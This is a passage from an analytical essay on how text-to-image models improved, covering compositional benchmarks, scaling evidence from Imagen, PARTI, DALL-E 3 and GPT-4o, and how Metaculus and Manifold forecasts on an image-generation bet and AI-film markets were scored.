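Suppose the scorer gives 0.9 to the bus, the microwave and the green, but 0.2 to the purple. A human judge would fail the picture, but this method gives it about 0.62. The method ranks pictures well, putting a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 94% of the time. But it gives Gemini an average of 45%, while people found only 31% of the pictures fully correct, so an automatic GenEval 2 score is not the share of prompts that a model gets right.

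Other scorers have done worse. *SANEval* (2026) reports that, in a comparison run by its own developers, scores from GenEval and the later version of T2I-CompBench had almost no correlation with human ratings. SANEval's own method had a correlation of only 0.22, which the paper describes as modest.

Some GenEval 2 prompts are already becoming too easy. *CAST* (2026) found that Flux.2-dev scored at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800 prompts before any extra training. Developers have also begun to train for this kind of test. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes 50,000 training prompts made for GenEval 2 and keeps the official 800 for evaluation. Keeping them separate rules out memorising the test prompts, but a higher score after training may show only that the model has learned to handle sentences built from GenEval 2's templates.

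In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for the hardest prompts they could find. Their 801 prompts include one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture must first pass easy checks, such as whether it shows many dice. Software then draws boxes or lines on it, a second model checks that they are in the right place, and a fixed program does the counting or measuring. Under the strict score, a picture must meet every hard requirement.

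| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | Against common sense | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 17 | 11 | 28 | 24 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10 | 10 | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 15 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 13 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 41 | 27 | 38 | 41 |

These strict scores, in per cent, are also from outside researchers. They are low by design and do not mean that Nano Banana Pro fails three-quarters of ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues mention that GPT-Image-2 scored 74.6% on GenExam, a test based on school and university subjects, but only 10% on GenOlympiad. The scores may even be slightly too high, because the software leaves out a task when it cannot locate the objects in the picture, which can happen because the model drew the wrong ones.

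The last two rows help to separate the ability to work out what a prompt requires from the ability to draw it. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 7% to 56% on tasks that require a calculation, such as choosing numbers for the dice, but fell from 18% to 13% on spatial tasks. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to draw the scene instead of using an image generator. On quantity it scored more than twice as high as any image generator working from the original prompts. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, which an image generator has no simple way to do. However, Hu and colleagues found the program-drawn images less attractive.

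GenOlympiad has no separate category for attaching colours to objects, the skill that the first DALL-E's hedgehog illustrated. Negation, which the wager also left out, now has its own tests. *NegT2IBench* (2026) describes prompts in which every object must appear but some stated attributes or relations must not hold. A language model therefore cannot solve them by deleting the object, as it could with the snail. The main finding of *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) is that models still often draw what the prompt rules out. Vatsa and colleagues trace the difficulty partly to training data, which almost never state that something is absent.

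## Developers' reports on whether scale alone brought the improvement

Benchmark scores show that image generators improved, but they don't show why. Developers are better able to find out, because they can train two versions of a model that differ in one respect and compare the results.

The original dispute was partly about what would bring improvement. Alexander told Vitor that "you really do just need scale". After seeing Imagen's pictures, he wrote more cautiously on Astral Codex Ten that they were some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. Vitor thought a real solution would need an internal model of the world, and Marcus had long argued for explicit symbol manipulation.

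CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, separates two hypotheses that it credits to Gwern, who later judged the bet. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that enlarging existing designs, with more data and computing power, is enough. The weak one holds that size accounts for most of the progress, but developers must also remove particular bottlenecks with better designs. Both hypotheses are about progress towards very powerful AI, but the distinction suits this dispute too. Alexander's phrase "You really do just need scale" fits the strong hypothesis, while his "scaling and normal progress" is closer to the weak one.

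### Imagen and the size of the text encoder

Saharia and colleagues, who developed Imagen, tested something close to Alexander's guess that "a slightly better language model" would fix most of DALL-E 2's problems. They attached text encoders of several sizes to an image network with 300 million parameters, and separately enlarged the image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. Both changes helped, but enlarging the encoder helped more.

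The image network grew about sevenfold, while the T5 encoders ranged from tens of millions of parameters to T5-XXL's 4.6 billion. Some of the encoder's advantage may come from that wider range.

The measurements were also poorly suited to testing compositionality. The researchers used ordinary photo captions and two automatic scores, FID and the CLIP score. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures without using the prompt. The CLIP score measures how close CLIP's embedding of a picture is to its embedding of the caption. Those embeddings often don't capture who is doing what to whom, so a generator could get much better at arrangement with little change in its CLIP score. Saharia's team acknowledged that CLIP was also ineffective at counting.

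The human raters' preference for T5-XXL over CLIP on the harder DrawBench prompts is more relevant, but the two encoders differed in both size and training, so the result doesn't show how much size contributed. The size of the image network also mattered. Versions with 300 million parameters did so badly on DrawBench that the researchers trained new ones with a billion before comparing the encoders.

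Imagen also relied on a technique called guidance, which has little to do with size. At each step, the model predicts the picture once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = w × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − w) × (prediction without prompt).

If w is 1, the model uses only its prediction with the prompt. If w is 5, it takes five times that prediction and subtracts four times its prediction without the prompt. Higher values make the picture fit the prompt better, but they also spoil it by pushing pixel values out of their permitted range. Imagen's developers rescaled the values at every step, which improved both realism and the match with the prompt.

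### PARTI at four sizes

Google's other 2022 model, PARTI, provides the cleanest test of scale. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, treated drawing as a kind of translation, from words into a sequence of picture fragments:

1. A tokenizer learns a vocabulary of 8,192 visual "words" and represents each training picture as 1,024 of them, in a grid of 32 by 32.
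2. A network reads the prompt and predicts these tokens one at a time, taking account of the tokens it has already chosen. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.
3. The tokenizer turns the finished sequence back into a picture, and another network enlarges it.

The researchers trained four sizes on the same mixture of data with the same tokenizer. Lower FID scores are better.

| Parameters | FID on ordinary photo captions |
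|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The gains in FID score shrank as the model grew. Roughly doubling it from 350 million to 750 million parameters improved the score by 3.4 points, while the nearly sevenfold increase from 3 billion to 20 billion improved it by only 0.9. But FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, and Yu's team found that the largest model's advantage showed mainly on difficult prompts.

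Human raters thought the 20-billion-parameter model matched the prompt better than the 3-billion one in 62.7% of cases, on a set of about 1,600 prompts. It did better on every type of difficulty, especially writing, unusual viewpoints and imaginary scenes. In the published examples, only the largest model drew a Porsche 356 correctly. It also spelled "Welcome Friends!" correctly on a kangaroo's sign and drew the right number of animals for "four cats surrounding a dog". For an astronaut riding a horse by a river with water lilies, the 3-billion model was sometimes as good.

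A 62.7% preference does not show how many pictures were correct. If raters chose the correct picture whenever exactly one of the two was correct, and otherwise chose at random, the larger model's success rate would be about 25 percentage points higher, since each extra point of success adds half a point to the preference. Real raters also reward partial success, so the true gain could be quite different.

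PARTI is therefore good evidence that scale alone can improve how well pictures match prompts. One small complication is that the 20-billion-parameter model's text encoder had extra training before it was trained on pictures. Yu and colleagues had found that this helped the 3-billion-parameter model only marginally, whereas Imagen benefited greatly from a language model. PARTI's encoder also lost some of its general language ability once training on pictures began, while Imagen's developers had frozen theirs.

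Even with 20 billion parameters, however, PARTI passed only two of the wager's five prompts by Alexander's scoring. Imagen, whose encoder and three image networks had a total of about 7.6 billion, passed three by the same scoring, though Surge AI later judged that it had passed only one. Five prompts are too few to establish which design was better, but the results give no sign that the larger model had an advantage.

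### DALL-E 3 and machine-written captions

In 2023 OpenAI tried improving the text that its generators learned from. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, argued that captions from the internet rarely mention where things are, how many there are or what colour they are. Many barely describe the picture. The text for one photograph of a bathtub began "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

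The researchers trained a captioning model to write new descriptions of images. One photograph's original caption was a plumber's advertisement. The model instead described a white freestanding tub against a wooden wall, with three pendant lights above it. A generator can learn what "above" means from the new caption, but not from the advertisement.

To measure the effect of captions, the developers trained three otherwise identical generators on the same pictures. One learned from the original captions, the second mostly from short machine-written captions, and the third mostly from long ones. For the second and third, 5% of the captions were originals. On prompts taken from original captions, these two models got slightly higher CLIP scores than the first, though all the scores fell between roughly 26 and 27 out of 100. The improvement was much clearer on long, detailed prompts. In a further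 comparison, the CLIP score rose with the proportion of machine-written captions, up to 95%, the highest tested.

This experiment held the size and design of the generator constant, so it shows that better training text can help without any increase in scale. But its CLIP scores have the same weakness as Imagen's. The more relevant tests compared the finished DALL-E 3 with DALL-E 2:

| Test | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
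|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, original prompts | 49.0% | 70.4% |
| DrawBench, prompts expanded by GPT-4 | 52.4% | 81.0% |
| Attaching colours to objects | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Attaching shapes to objects | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Attaching textures to objects | 63.7% | 80.7% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate its cause. DALL-E 3 was a scaled-up version of the experimental model and included several other improvements. Both models used a T5 text encoder, whereas DALL-E 2 used CLIP's. Betker and colleagues warned against attributing the whole difference to captions. Expanding the prompts with GPT-4 added 10.6 points for DALL-E 3 but only 3.4 for DALL-E 2, probably because DALL-E 3 had learned from long captions and worked best with long prompts.

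OpenAI's marking was also more lenient than the wager's. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that could view images judge the DrawBench pictures and told it not to "nitpick". It did no better than chance on counting tasks. Human raters also preferred DALL-E 3. If OpenAI's ratings follow the usual Elo scale, DALL-E 3's 141-point lead over DALL-E 2 on DrawBench means that raters would choose its picture about 69% of the time.

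DALL-E 3 was still unreliable with "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". Betker and colleagues blamed the captioning model, which was itself unreliable about where objects were. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because the captioning model worked from CLIP's embedding of each picture, and those embeddings capture arrangement poorly. It also fits the wager's results from January 2024, when DALL-E 3 usually put the hat on the cat but never put the bell on the llama's tail. OpenAI also gave a horse riding an astronaut as an example of a common failure.

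### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which won Alexander the bet, had a different design from DALL-E 3. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), its image generation sits "deep in the architecture" of a model that also handles text, and is autoregressive rather than diffusion-based like DALL-E's. ChatGPT had to pass a written prompt to DALL-E 3 as a separate generator, whereas GPT-4o can draw on the whole conversation and everything else it has learned.

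PARTI and the first DALL-E had already drawn images autoregressively before 2025. The more important change that year was combining this method with a large general-purpose language model.

In its March 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4o on the "joint distribution of online images and text", followed by "aggressive post-training". Post-training usually means further training on selected examples or ratings, but OpenAI did not say what it had used. A sample picture in the announcement shows a whiteboard diagram in which a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) produces tokens and a diffusion stage turns them into pixels. GPT-4o may work this way, but the picture is meant to demonstrate realistic handwriting, and OpenAI did not confirm in the announcement that the diagram is accurate.

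OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Its example is a grid of 16 items, including a red triangle and an orange cat in a black baseball cap. This tests binding and order, but few of the items interact. OpenAI labelled the picture the best of five attempts and gave no success rate.

The announcement does not give the model's size or the amount of training data, and it reports no experiment that changed one part at a time. It is therefore much weaker evidence about what caused the improvement than the papers on Imagen, PARTI and DALL-E 3.

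Less is known about newer systems that plan a picture before generating it. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, but the label doesn't show how much planning or checking contributes to the result. On GenOlympiad, rewriting the prompts with a language model more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score but lowered its spatial score. Planning in words can therefore greatly improve overall results without a larger image generator.

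### How the two predictions did

| Generator | Disclosed size | What its developer tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen (2022) | About 7.6 billion parameters | Size and kind of text encoder, size of image network, several design choices |
| PARTI (2022) | 20 billion parameters | Overall size |
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | Not disclosed | Type and proportion of machine-written captions |
| GPT-4o (2025) | Not disclosed | Nothing in the announcement |

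Alexander was right that better language modelling would matter. Imagen used a stronger language model to read prompts, DALL-E 3 used GPT-4 to expand them, and GPT-4o made image generation part of a language model. However, his "slightly better" and "a few months" were both too optimistic.

His stronger claim, that scale alone would be enough, has less support. In 2022 he expected DALL-E 3 to be much bigger than DALL-E 2 but otherwise hardly different, and thought it would solve the earlier model's problems. DALL-E 3 actually had a new kind of text encoder, rewritten training captions and a language model to expand its prompts, and it still passed only two of the wager's five prompts. PARTI's results show that scale helps, but no developer has shown that enlarging DALL-E 2's design would have been enough.

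"Normal progress" is much easier to defend because it covers better captions, guidance and a new encoder. But the phrase is so broad that almost any improvement short of a completely different kind of AI would have counted in its favour, so it is a weak prediction about causes, even though it matched what happened.

The developers disclosed nothing that amounts to the change Marcus wanted. All four generators are neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and their developers describe no added machinery for storing and manipulating structured propositions. One could argue that GPT-4's expanded prompts served as an explicit plan for DALL-E 3, but a neural network wrote them and another interpreted them. The pictures that GPT-6 Astra drew by writing programs on GenOlympiad come closer, because a program states each object and position explicitly. However, they came more than a year after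 the wager ended, and a neural network wrote those programs too.

Vitor's requirement is harder to assess because the developers evaluated the model's pictures and didn't test whether it had an internal representation of the world. A network could have learned such a representation without anyone building it in, so the absence of a new component doesn't prove him wrong about what a full solution needs.

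The missing details about GPT-4o matter to both sides. If the model was far larger than DALL-E 3, scale may explain much of the improvement, but so could better captions or post-training. If the post-training concentrated on compositional prompts, Marcus would have a stronger case that OpenAI had patched a known weakness.

OpenAI also has not said whether GPT-4o generates several candidates before showing one. PARTI's developers disclosed that they generated 16 pictures per prompt and had another model choose the best match. With 16 pictures and a perfect selector, a generator that is right only one time in five would show a correct picture 97% of the time. Nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that GPT-4o does this, but if it did, the five first attempts that won the bet would be weaker evidence of the generator's ability.

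## Forecasting-platform questions on image generation and their scores

Chen's January 2024 ruling against DALL-E 3 also resolved question 41 of 50 in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 prediction contest, which was whether an image model would win Alexander's bet that year "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The answer was No. This did not affect the bet, which had a different judge and almost 17 months left to run.

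Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) gives the rules. Entrants gave each event a whole-number probability from 1% to 99%. In "Blind mode", which closed on 10 January 2023, they could research each question for at most five minutes and could not look at anyone else's forecast. In "Full mode", which closed on 1 February, they could use any source, including the anonymised Blind entries. About 3,300 people entered the first round and 460 the second. Alexander was to settle the questions himself, so naming Chen in this one kept Alexander from ruling on his own bet. Metaculus and Manifold also put the 50 questions to their own users.

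### Dating the 90% and the 62%

Metaculus shows a forecast of 90%, while Alexander wrote in 2025 that prediction markets had given 62%. The two figures may come from quite different dates.

Metaculus opened the question on 22 December 2022 and closed it on 31 December 2023, with 85 forecasters. Its page shows a community forecast of 90%, with a range of 86% to 91%, but doesn't date it. Metaculus hid the forecasts until 10 January 2023 and set 12 January as the "spot scoring time", when it scores the current forecast. A 90% forecast from that date would mainly have been a prediction about a year of progress, whereas 90% at closing would mainly have been a judgement about DALL-E 3, which people could already use.

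The 62% is easier to date, to about the first week of January 2024. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing copied from Manifold's data, gives it as the last price in a market with 187 traders. One of those traders quotes the same price in *2023 prediction evaluations*, a review of his year's bets, and says the market is "waiting for the judge". He wrote this after the year ended, and Chen published his ruling on 8 January 2024. No new model could affect the answer by then, so traders were forecasting what Chen would say about existing models.

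The review also records that in mid-February 2023 the trader bought 270 mana's worth of No shares (mana is Manifold's play money), filling a standing offer to buy Yes at 71%. The price was therefore lower at the end of the year than in February, even though OpenAI had released DALL-E 3 in between. It may have moved a good deal in the meantime.

### What the forecasts scored

Since the answer was No, each forecast's Brier score is the square of its probability:

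- 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81.
- 71% scores 0.71² = 0.50.
- 62% scores 0.62² = 0.38.

All three did worse than a 50% forecast, which always scores 0.25. Because the score squares the error, the 90% forecast gets more than twice the penalty of the 62% one, though both were on the wrong side.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten recommended a different measure, cross-entropy, which is −log(x), where x is the probability given to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the three forecasts score 2.30, 1.24 and 0.97, against 0.69 for a 50% forecast. The two measures always rank forecasts on a single question in the same order, but cross-entropy penalizes confident errors more heavily. Raising the probability of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty by about a fifth but doubles the cross-entropy penalty. Over many questions, the choice of measure can change which forecaster scores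 best.

Accounts differ on which measure the contest used. *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (2024), a project by one of the entrants, says Brier scores decided the prizes. Alexander says that Eric Neyman, who did the calculations, used Metaculus's scoring function. Alexander later announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* that the scoring criteria were ambiguous and that a second reading produced a different set of winners.

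Metaculus also gives its community a "peer score" of 3.2 on the question. A peer score compares a forecast with those of the other participants, so a small positive number means the combined forecast did slightly better than a typical participant's, which is possible even when nearly everyone is wrong.

### Too early, or wrong about the judge?

For the answer to be Yes, a model had to draw three of the five scenes well enough, and Chen had to agree that it had. Let m be the probability that some model in 2023 would satisfy a reasonable judge, and j the probability that Chen would then accept it. If Chen would never pass a model that a reasonable judge would fail, the forecast should be

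P(Yes) = m × j.

A forecaster who was 85% sure that the models would succeed and 85% sure that Chen would agree should have forecast 72%, close to the February price. Even someone certain that the models would succeed had to be 90% sure of Chen's agreement to forecast 90%, and Chen had already accepted only one of the three passes Alexander claimed.

The trader bought No because of this second factor, writing, "Always know your judge." He agreed with Chen that Alexander had not yet won, but thought Chen's real standard was closer to whether people could reconstruct the prompt from the picture. He was only partly right about the standard, because Surge AI based both verdicts mainly on raters who compared the pictures with the prompts. Still, he correctly expected a strict ruling.

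Before that ruling, Alexander also tested DALL-E 3 himself, with two pictures for each prompt. He saw one clear pass, one that could go either way, one failure that more attempts might fix, and two that seemed beyond repair. That is compatible with Chen's two passes and a near miss. A more lenient judge might have accepted one of the foxes and given Alexander his third pass. But DALL-E 3 had clearly failed the llama and the raven, so it had to succeed on all three of the other prompts. Chen's strictness mattered only because the model was so close to the threshold, which the optimists had expected it to clear easily.

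In February 2023 a forecaster could be wrong about the models, the judge or both. By January 2024 anyone with access to DALL-E 3 could generate the pictures and look at them, so the 62% came from misjudging either how good the pictures were or how Chen would see them.

The optimists were right about the direction of progress. Chen ruled against DALL-E 3 but wrote that Surge was "still confident the bet will be won by 2025". By Alexander's scoring, Imagen 3 met the wager's terms in December 2024, and GPT-4o won it for him the following June.

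A question about a single year gives no credit for correctly expecting a win that comes later. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a win at 62% by the end of 2023 and 95% by June 2025, while a pessimist puts it at 10% and 30%. If the win comes between those dates, the pessimist has a much better Brier score on the first question, 0.01 against 0.38 (lower is better). Averaged over both questions, the optimist scores 0.19 and the pessimist 0.25.

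But the optimists were off by more than a few weeks. If the chance of success was the same every month, the February price of 71% implies a monthly chance of about 11%, and better than even odds of success within six months. At that rate, success would take until December 2024 or later only about 7% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since models arrive in jumps, and it uses Alexander's verdict on Imagen 3 because Chen never gave one. Even so, the delay is long enough to suggest that traders expected success too soon and were not simply unlucky.

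### Text, chessboards and a better DALL-E

Some Manifold users opened markets on other things that image generators did badly. *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) was about spelling. On 1 December 2023, the market's creator would ask Midjourney five times for an overgrown concrete building with a neon sign saying "Pizza" on top, producing 20 pictures. The market would resolve Yes if at least ten spelled the word correctly. In March 2023, one picture in 20 did. A later retest gave the same result, and the market resolved No.

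Traders noted that by then DeepFloyd's model could already write legible text and DALL-E 3 handled the exact prompt. One trader reported that Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had said the company had the feature working internally and was debating whether to include it in the next version. The market's creator explained that Midjourney did not value text much and had other priorities. Another trader called the market's history a good example of "the AI bias on Manifold", meaning too much optimism about AI. That may be fair, but traders misjudged one company's release schedule more than what image generators could do.

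Manifold's *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?* came even closer to resolving Yes. It required a new model that OpenAI and commentators generally considered better across a broad range of prompts. OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, twelve weeks after the deadline, so the question, which had 38 traders, resolved No. Anyone who had confidently predicted Yes scored as badly as they would have if the model had arrived a decade late.

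Another question in the contest was whether a successful deepfake "causing real damage" would make the front page of a major news source in 2023. Deepfakes are convincing fake pictures, videos or voice recordings of real people. The question resolved Yes.

| Question | Source and date of the probability | Chance of Yes | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an image model win Alexander's bet in 2023? | Metaculus, undated | 90% | No | 0.81 |
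| The same | Manifold, mid-February 2023 | 71% | No | 0.50 |
| The same | Manifold, early January 2024 | 62% | No | 0.38 |
| Will Midjourney spell "Pizza" correctly in half its pictures? | Manifold, probably autumn 2023 | 36% | No | 0.13 |
| Will a damaging deepfake make a front page in 2023? | Metaculus, mid-February 2023 | 35% | Yes | 0.42 |
| The same | Manifold, mid-February 2023 | 39% | Yes | 0.37 |
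| The same | Manifold, last price | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

This is a small convenience sample from a search for well-known image milestones, and it includes only questions with both a recorded probability and a known outcome. The probabilities also come from different stages of each question, and late forecasts are easier. For example, the deepfake market fell from 0.37 to 0.01 largely because the year passed.

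The average score is 0.34 if each of the three questions counts once, with Manifold's February prices used for the bet and the deepfake. That is worse than always forecasting 50%. But if the questions were independent, a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly on three such questions about 18% of the time. Three questions are too few to tell whether Manifold was bad at forecasting image generation.

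### How strict each test was

The best-of-ten rule made each of the wager's prompts fairly easy to pass. Other market creators chose much stricter rules. Manifold's *Will an AI image generation model successfully generate a proper chess board* ran until 31 July 2025 and was about the starting position of a chess game. A comment on the market mentions needing nine correct boards in ten attempts.

| Test | Pictures that must be right | Success rate needed for an even chance of passing |
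|---|---|---|
| One prompt in the wager | 1 of 10 | 7% |
| Midjourney's neon sign | 10 of 20 | 48% |
| Chess starting position | 9 of 10 | 84% |

These rates assume that the pictures succeed or fail independently. A model that is right 5% of the time, the rate Midjourney's test in March 2023 suggested, would pass a given prompt in the wager 40% of the time, but would have less than one chance in ten million of getting ten neon signs right out of 20. A forecaster could therefore be right to give very different probabilities to two questions about the same model.

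A chessboard is also hard to draw correctly, because each of the 32 pieces has its own square and one wrong piece makes the picture a failure. One user posted a board from GPT-4o's image tool and called it "extremely close", but someone replied that the king and queen were indistinguishable.

### How accurate the platforms were overall

The contest gives a rare direct comparison between the platforms, since Metaculus and Manifold users forecast the same 50 events. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports where each would have placed as a contestant:

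| Forecaster | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier tournaments) | 70th |
| Manifold | 89th |
| Average of all participants | 95th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 98th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |

Alexander concluded that Metaculus beat the prediction markets and that most people who outscored it had been lucky. Metaculus gives more weight to forecasters with good records, which may explain part of its lead. He was surprised by how poorly Manifold did. Its markets averaged about 150 traders but did worse than the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen contestants, so trading seemed to be "subtracting value". He suggested that someone check this.

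A Manifold user argued that the result should not be taken at face value because the site was much smaller at the start of 2023 and had since improved. The fifty questions were also not all independent. Several concerned the war in Ukraine, the American presidential race or the price of Bitcoin, so one unexpected event could affect several answers.

The ranking is also weak evidence of how well each platform forecasts AI. Metaculus ranked near the top overall, yet the 90% it shows for the bet was further from the truth than either of Manifold's recorded prices. A score of 0.81 on one of 50 questions adds only 0.016 to the average. A platform could misjudge every AI question in such a contest and still do well by forecasting elections and wars accurately.

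The trader's review allows a rough check of Manifold's accuracy on AI questions alone. In mid-February 2023, Manifold gave 71% for the bet and 42% for an AI winning a programming competition, which both came out No. It gave 39% for the deepfake, 91% for an expected OpenAI release and 85% for a video generator, which all came out Yes. The average Brier score is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. However, except for the bet, the trader had just moved the market to these levels, so they partly reflect his own opinion.

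Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. *AI forecasting two years in* reported that the crowd on Hypermind, another forecasting site, had for the second year in a row set its forecast too low for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to compare language models. The article's author had warned at the time that Hypermind's median of 72.5% seemed too low, because combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. Crowds were too optimistic about Alexander's bet but too pessimistic about MMLU, which is a reason not to correct every AI forecast in the same direction.

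### Who settles a market

The person who opens a market on Manifold usually decides its outcome. For the Midjourney market, the creator wrote the prompt, ran the test and counted the correct signs. Manifold tagged a comment by the creator as coming from someone who had bet on No, so the creator had a stake in the result. This probably did little harm, because any Midjourney subscriber could run the same prompt and object to a false count. A biased decision would be harder to challenge on a question that depends on taste, such as whether a new model is "generally considered" better than DALL-E 3.

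The creator's rules also favoured Yes in one respect. The creator could test once a day, and a success before the deadline would settle the market, while an early failure would not. A model that spells the sign correctly 30% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single test of 20 pictures, but a 77% chance of passing at least one of 30 tests. Midjourney was so far below the standard that this made no difference, but it would have mattered for a borderline model. The creator later pointed traders to a permanent market on when Midjourney would first manage the task, which avoids the arbitrary year.

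Creators can also change what a question means after people have bet on it. On 25 June 2025, about five weeks before the chessboard market's deadline, its creator was considering whether a prompt could include a picture as well as text. Four days later, Manifold recorded the decision that only text would count. The ruling was sensible for a market about drawing from a description, since a model given a picture of the board would only have to copy it. But anyone who had bought Yes expecting picture prompts to count lost money because of a rule added after they bought.

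The deepfake question had worse problems. Its wording left "real damage" undefined. When Alexander published the contest, one reader said the prediction had arguably come true in 2022, when a fake video showed the Ukrainian president telling his soldiers to surrender. At the end of 2023, the price stood at about 90% because traders were unsure how the question would resolve. *2023 prediction evaluations* reports a loss of 153 mana on it, and its author still did not know which article had counted or who had been harmed. A Brier score for this question partly measures how well people guessed Alexander's reading of it.

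With play money, one newcomer could also shift a small market by many points. In the Midjourney market, a purchase of 100 mana was enough to move the price from 39% to 36%, and Manifold offered new users 1,000 mana to start with. Better-informed traders can push the price back, but not always far enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), Alexander discussed another 2023 market, unrelated to AI, in which superforecasters and traders with track records had placed the biggest bets on No, while the biggest Yes bets came from people with no such record. He had bet on it himself and made "a nice profit".

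Traders also have to leave their mana in a market until it resolves. If an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year and traders want a 5% return for tying up their money, they will pay at most 0.99/1.05 = 0.94 for a share in No, so the price of Yes can stay near 6%. The reviewer saw this in several markets, where he thought that small remaining probabilities were partly "the interest rate". This effect can't explain the price of Alexander's bet in February 2023, when a share in No cost about 0.29. A trader who thought the chances were even would have expected a 72% return by the end of the year.

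## Forecasting-platform questions on video and film

The largest forecasting question to come out of this dispute is about films. In 2023 Alexander opened Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full*, a market on whether an AI could by then make a complete, high-quality film from a prompt such as "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film. It can be recognizable as AI-made "as long as it's pretty good", and the AI need not be available to the public if someone confirms that it exists.

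Alexander was much more doubtful than the traders. In February 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), he gave a 2% chance that by 2028 an AI could make a film equal in quality to existing big-budget movies. A year later the market was at about 30%. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the market's "pretty good" is an easier standard than Alexander's "equal in quality". He also gave 40% to a short cartoon clip that "kind of resembles what you want". That was too cautious, since video generators were making convincing short clips by 2025.

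### How the price moved

| Date | Price of Yes | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2024 | About 30% | |
| Mid-February 2024 | About 40% | OpenAI had previewed Sora, its video generator |
| 23 February 2025 | 40% | |
| 3 April 2025 | 37% | |
| 24 May 2025 | 38% | Google had released Veo 3, which generates video with sound |
| 18 April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI had announced that it would close Sora |
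| 10 June 2026 | 32% | |

The ten-point jump in February 2024, which Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), followed a preview of Sora, which the public could not yet use. One of the biggest holders of No shares was not persuaded. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Sora's pictures were very good but its world was inconsistent, with characters changing their clothes and hair and some walking into the ground and disappearing. He expected these faults to get far worse in a film with several characters.

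The Manifold market was at 40% in February 2025, when it had 3,100 traders, and in April a single purchase of 2,500 mana moved it from 39% to 37%. After Veo 3 appeared, a trader remarked that the price had hardly changed. But a price that holds steady as the deadline approaches implies that traders have had some good news. If they had thought success equally likely in every month until 2028, the passing of time alone would have lowered the price from 40% in February 2025 to 26% in April 2026, which was the actual price that month. Traders probably expected success to come late, though, so some of the fall must reflect greater pessimism.

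The closure of Sora was one cause of the fall in price, as several traders bought No on the news. The investment firm Activant Capital's report *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026) says the consumer app reportedly used $15 million of computing a day and had earned $1.4 million in total. The closure was evidence about the cost of running a public video service, which the market does not require, and only indirect evidence about what video models could do. The price had recovered to 32% by June, when Manifold's *Markets by Scott Alexander* listed 4,463 traders.

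### Earlier questions that can be scored

Few resolved questions about video have both a recorded probability and an outcome. The table gives the Brier score for each (lower is better).

| Question | Type | Chance of Yes | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, is this video for real?" | Capability | 63%, last Metaculus forecast | No | 0.40 |
| "Wow this AI is very realistic" | Capability | 41%, last Metaculus forecast, 2016 | No | 0.17 |
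| Hollywood-level AI film by 2026 | Capability | 32%, market price in November 2022 | No, judging by press reports | 0.10 |
| A new video generator in 2023 | Release | 85%, Manifold, February 2023 | Yes | 0.02 |
| AI-generated film or episode on a major streaming service before September 2023 | Release | 1%, last RAND forecast | No | Under 0.001 |

The two oldest questions, Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #1* and *A is in the I of the beholder #2* (2016), had just over 100 forecasters each. Only the first question's title mentions video.

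Nintil called the market's 32% probability for a Hollywood-level film very high, put the chance below 5%, and offered to bet up to $5,000 at even odds. The blog's terms required a film of at least an hour, shown in cinemas or on a large streaming service, with good reviews. They allowed more human help than Alexander's, since someone could generate four versions of each ten-minute stretch and pick the best. In *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be*, Landymore (2026) wrote that nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster had reached cinemas by April 2026, so Nintil appears to have been right.

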